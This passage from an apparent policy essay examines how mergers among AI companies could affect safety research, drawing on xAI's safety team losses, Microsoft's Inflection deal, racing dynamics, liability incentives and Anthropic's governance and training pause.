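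Musk instead said that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He also said that safety was everyone's job at the company, not a separate department's. But a second former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. If so, his views explain the loss of the safety team better than the merger does.

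The merger may still have contributed. DuPont cut its central research more than a year before its merger took effect, and xAI might similarly have reorganized because a deal was coming. More people left afterwards, and Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that in March Musk said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". By then the safety team had two or three people, by Olson's count. But without a count from before the merger, we can't tell how many of the losses came after it.

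xAI is also a poor test of what happens when a safety team gets new leaders, because Musk ran both companies. A sale to a company with different views about safety could have gone much better or much worse for the team.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up with about 70 employees. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for the right to use its models. One of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman, had also co-founded DeepMind. Inflection remained a separate company but switched to selling AI services to other companies.

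Public accounts of the deal don't distinguish safety staff from other employees, so they provide no direct evidence about safety staff. The deal does raise the question of who is responsible for a company's safety promises. In 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary promises to the White House about AI safety. In a licence-and-hire deal, those promises formally remain with the old company, while most of the people who could carry them out now work for another one. This mattered less here than it would have with a buyer that hadn't made the same promises, as Microsoft had.

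### How a merger could help safety

Pooling computers could make some research possible. Suppose an experiment on a large model needs 10 units of computing power, and two companies each give their safety teams 6. Neither company can run the experiment alone, but the merged company can. Merging could also make a project possible if it needed people with a rare skill and each company had only half of them. These gains depend on the merged company keeping both safety budgets, which it might not do if it saw the two teams as duplicates.

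**Less racing** could help more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. A merger removes one competitor, so the merged company may feel able to spend longer on safety before each release.

In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay, and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a company's lead if its nearest rival were three months behind. If the company bought that rival and the next one were nine months behind, the same delay would use up less than a sixth of its lead.

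But Anthropic made this sacrifice while it had close rivals, so a company can slow down without a merger. The sacrifice was also smaller than a full six-week delay. According to Rojas, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will let it make up part of the lost time. It also chose to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, although Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60.

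A merger also leaves other competitors in place. In the same passage, Amodei said that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland argues that the United States can't slow down for long enough without an international agreement, because its lead over China is much shorter than the time needed. If Lifland is right, a merger between two American companies would allow them to slow down for only months, when making AI safe would take years. The merged company could also use its combined computers to develop AI faster, which would leave less time for safety research.

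### Regulation and liability

New laws could make safety research more valuable to any company, merged or not. Amodei has proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or independent organizations they license. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wants the government to block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, a company that closed its safety team might be unable to sell its next model.

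This would protect some kinds of research better than others. A company needs monitoring, filters and tests to pass an inspection, but it may not need a theory team unless inspectors ask for explanations that only theory can provide.

The possibility of lawsuits should also encourage safety, and more so at a larger company. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance each year and would cause damage of 1,000. A company worth 200 can't pay more than 200, so preventing the accident is worth only 2 a year to it. If it merges with a company of the same size, the merged company could lose 400, so prevention is worth 4 a year. Both amounts are far below the 10 a year that prevention is worth to society. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone won't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

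Liability could also discourage some research. If a team discovers a danger and the company sells the model anyway, the team's report could help prove in court that the company was careless. A company with more to lose might prefer not to investigate unless the law requires it.

### Leaders who value safety

The leaders' own views may matter more than any of these incentives, especially for research with no commercial return. Some companies also have rules that make it harder for shareholders to override those views. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes the company's legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters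 put to shareholders.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is designed to protect safety in particular, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also read the document as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, but a month later Anthropic announced one. Outsiders should therefore be careful about predicting a company's decisions from its formal documents.

The effect of a merger would depend on which company was the buyer. If Anthropic bought a rival, its rules would also cover the rival's researchers. If another company bought Anthropic, the new owner could replace those rules, but Anthropic's board and founders would first have to agree to the sale and could demand a guaranteed budget for alignment research as a condition. Earlier takeovers, such as SoftBank's purchase of Arm, suggest that the guarantee should set an amount of money or computing power for the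 research itself, not just a number of staff, and name someone who can enforce it.

### How strong is the evidence for each prediction?

No prediction here has strong support, because no study has compared alignment research at merged AI companies with alignment research at similar independent ones. In the table, "moderate" means that several studies in other industries agree, and "weak" means that the prediction rests mainly on theory or a few cases.

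| Prediction | Evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at the acquired company leave faster than the buyer's ordinary recruits | Moderate | Founders stay, and the team keeps its independence |
| The company combines monitoring teams that do the same job | Moderate | It keeps both models, or the teams' systems miss different things |
| If short of money, it cuts theory before monitoring | Moderate for companies under financial pressure, weak for mergers | A protected budget, or a law that requires the research |
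| It publishes less safety research | Weak | Recruits or regulators reward openness |
| With plenty of money, it funds more research that benefits the whole industry | Weak | New leaders don't value the work |
| It rarely buys safety research to stop it | Weak | A finding threatens sales and nobody else is likely to discover it |
| It spends longer on safety before each release | Weak | Another rival is close behind |

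Better data would make these predictions easier to test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its own figures. If two companies reported these figures before and after merging, outsiders could see whether the share for safety fell.

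Comparing research before and after a merger would first require combining the two companies' earlier figures, as with research intensity. Publications are another measure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. A team can stop publishing without closing, so it would also help to follow the researchers and ask those who left whether their projects continued.
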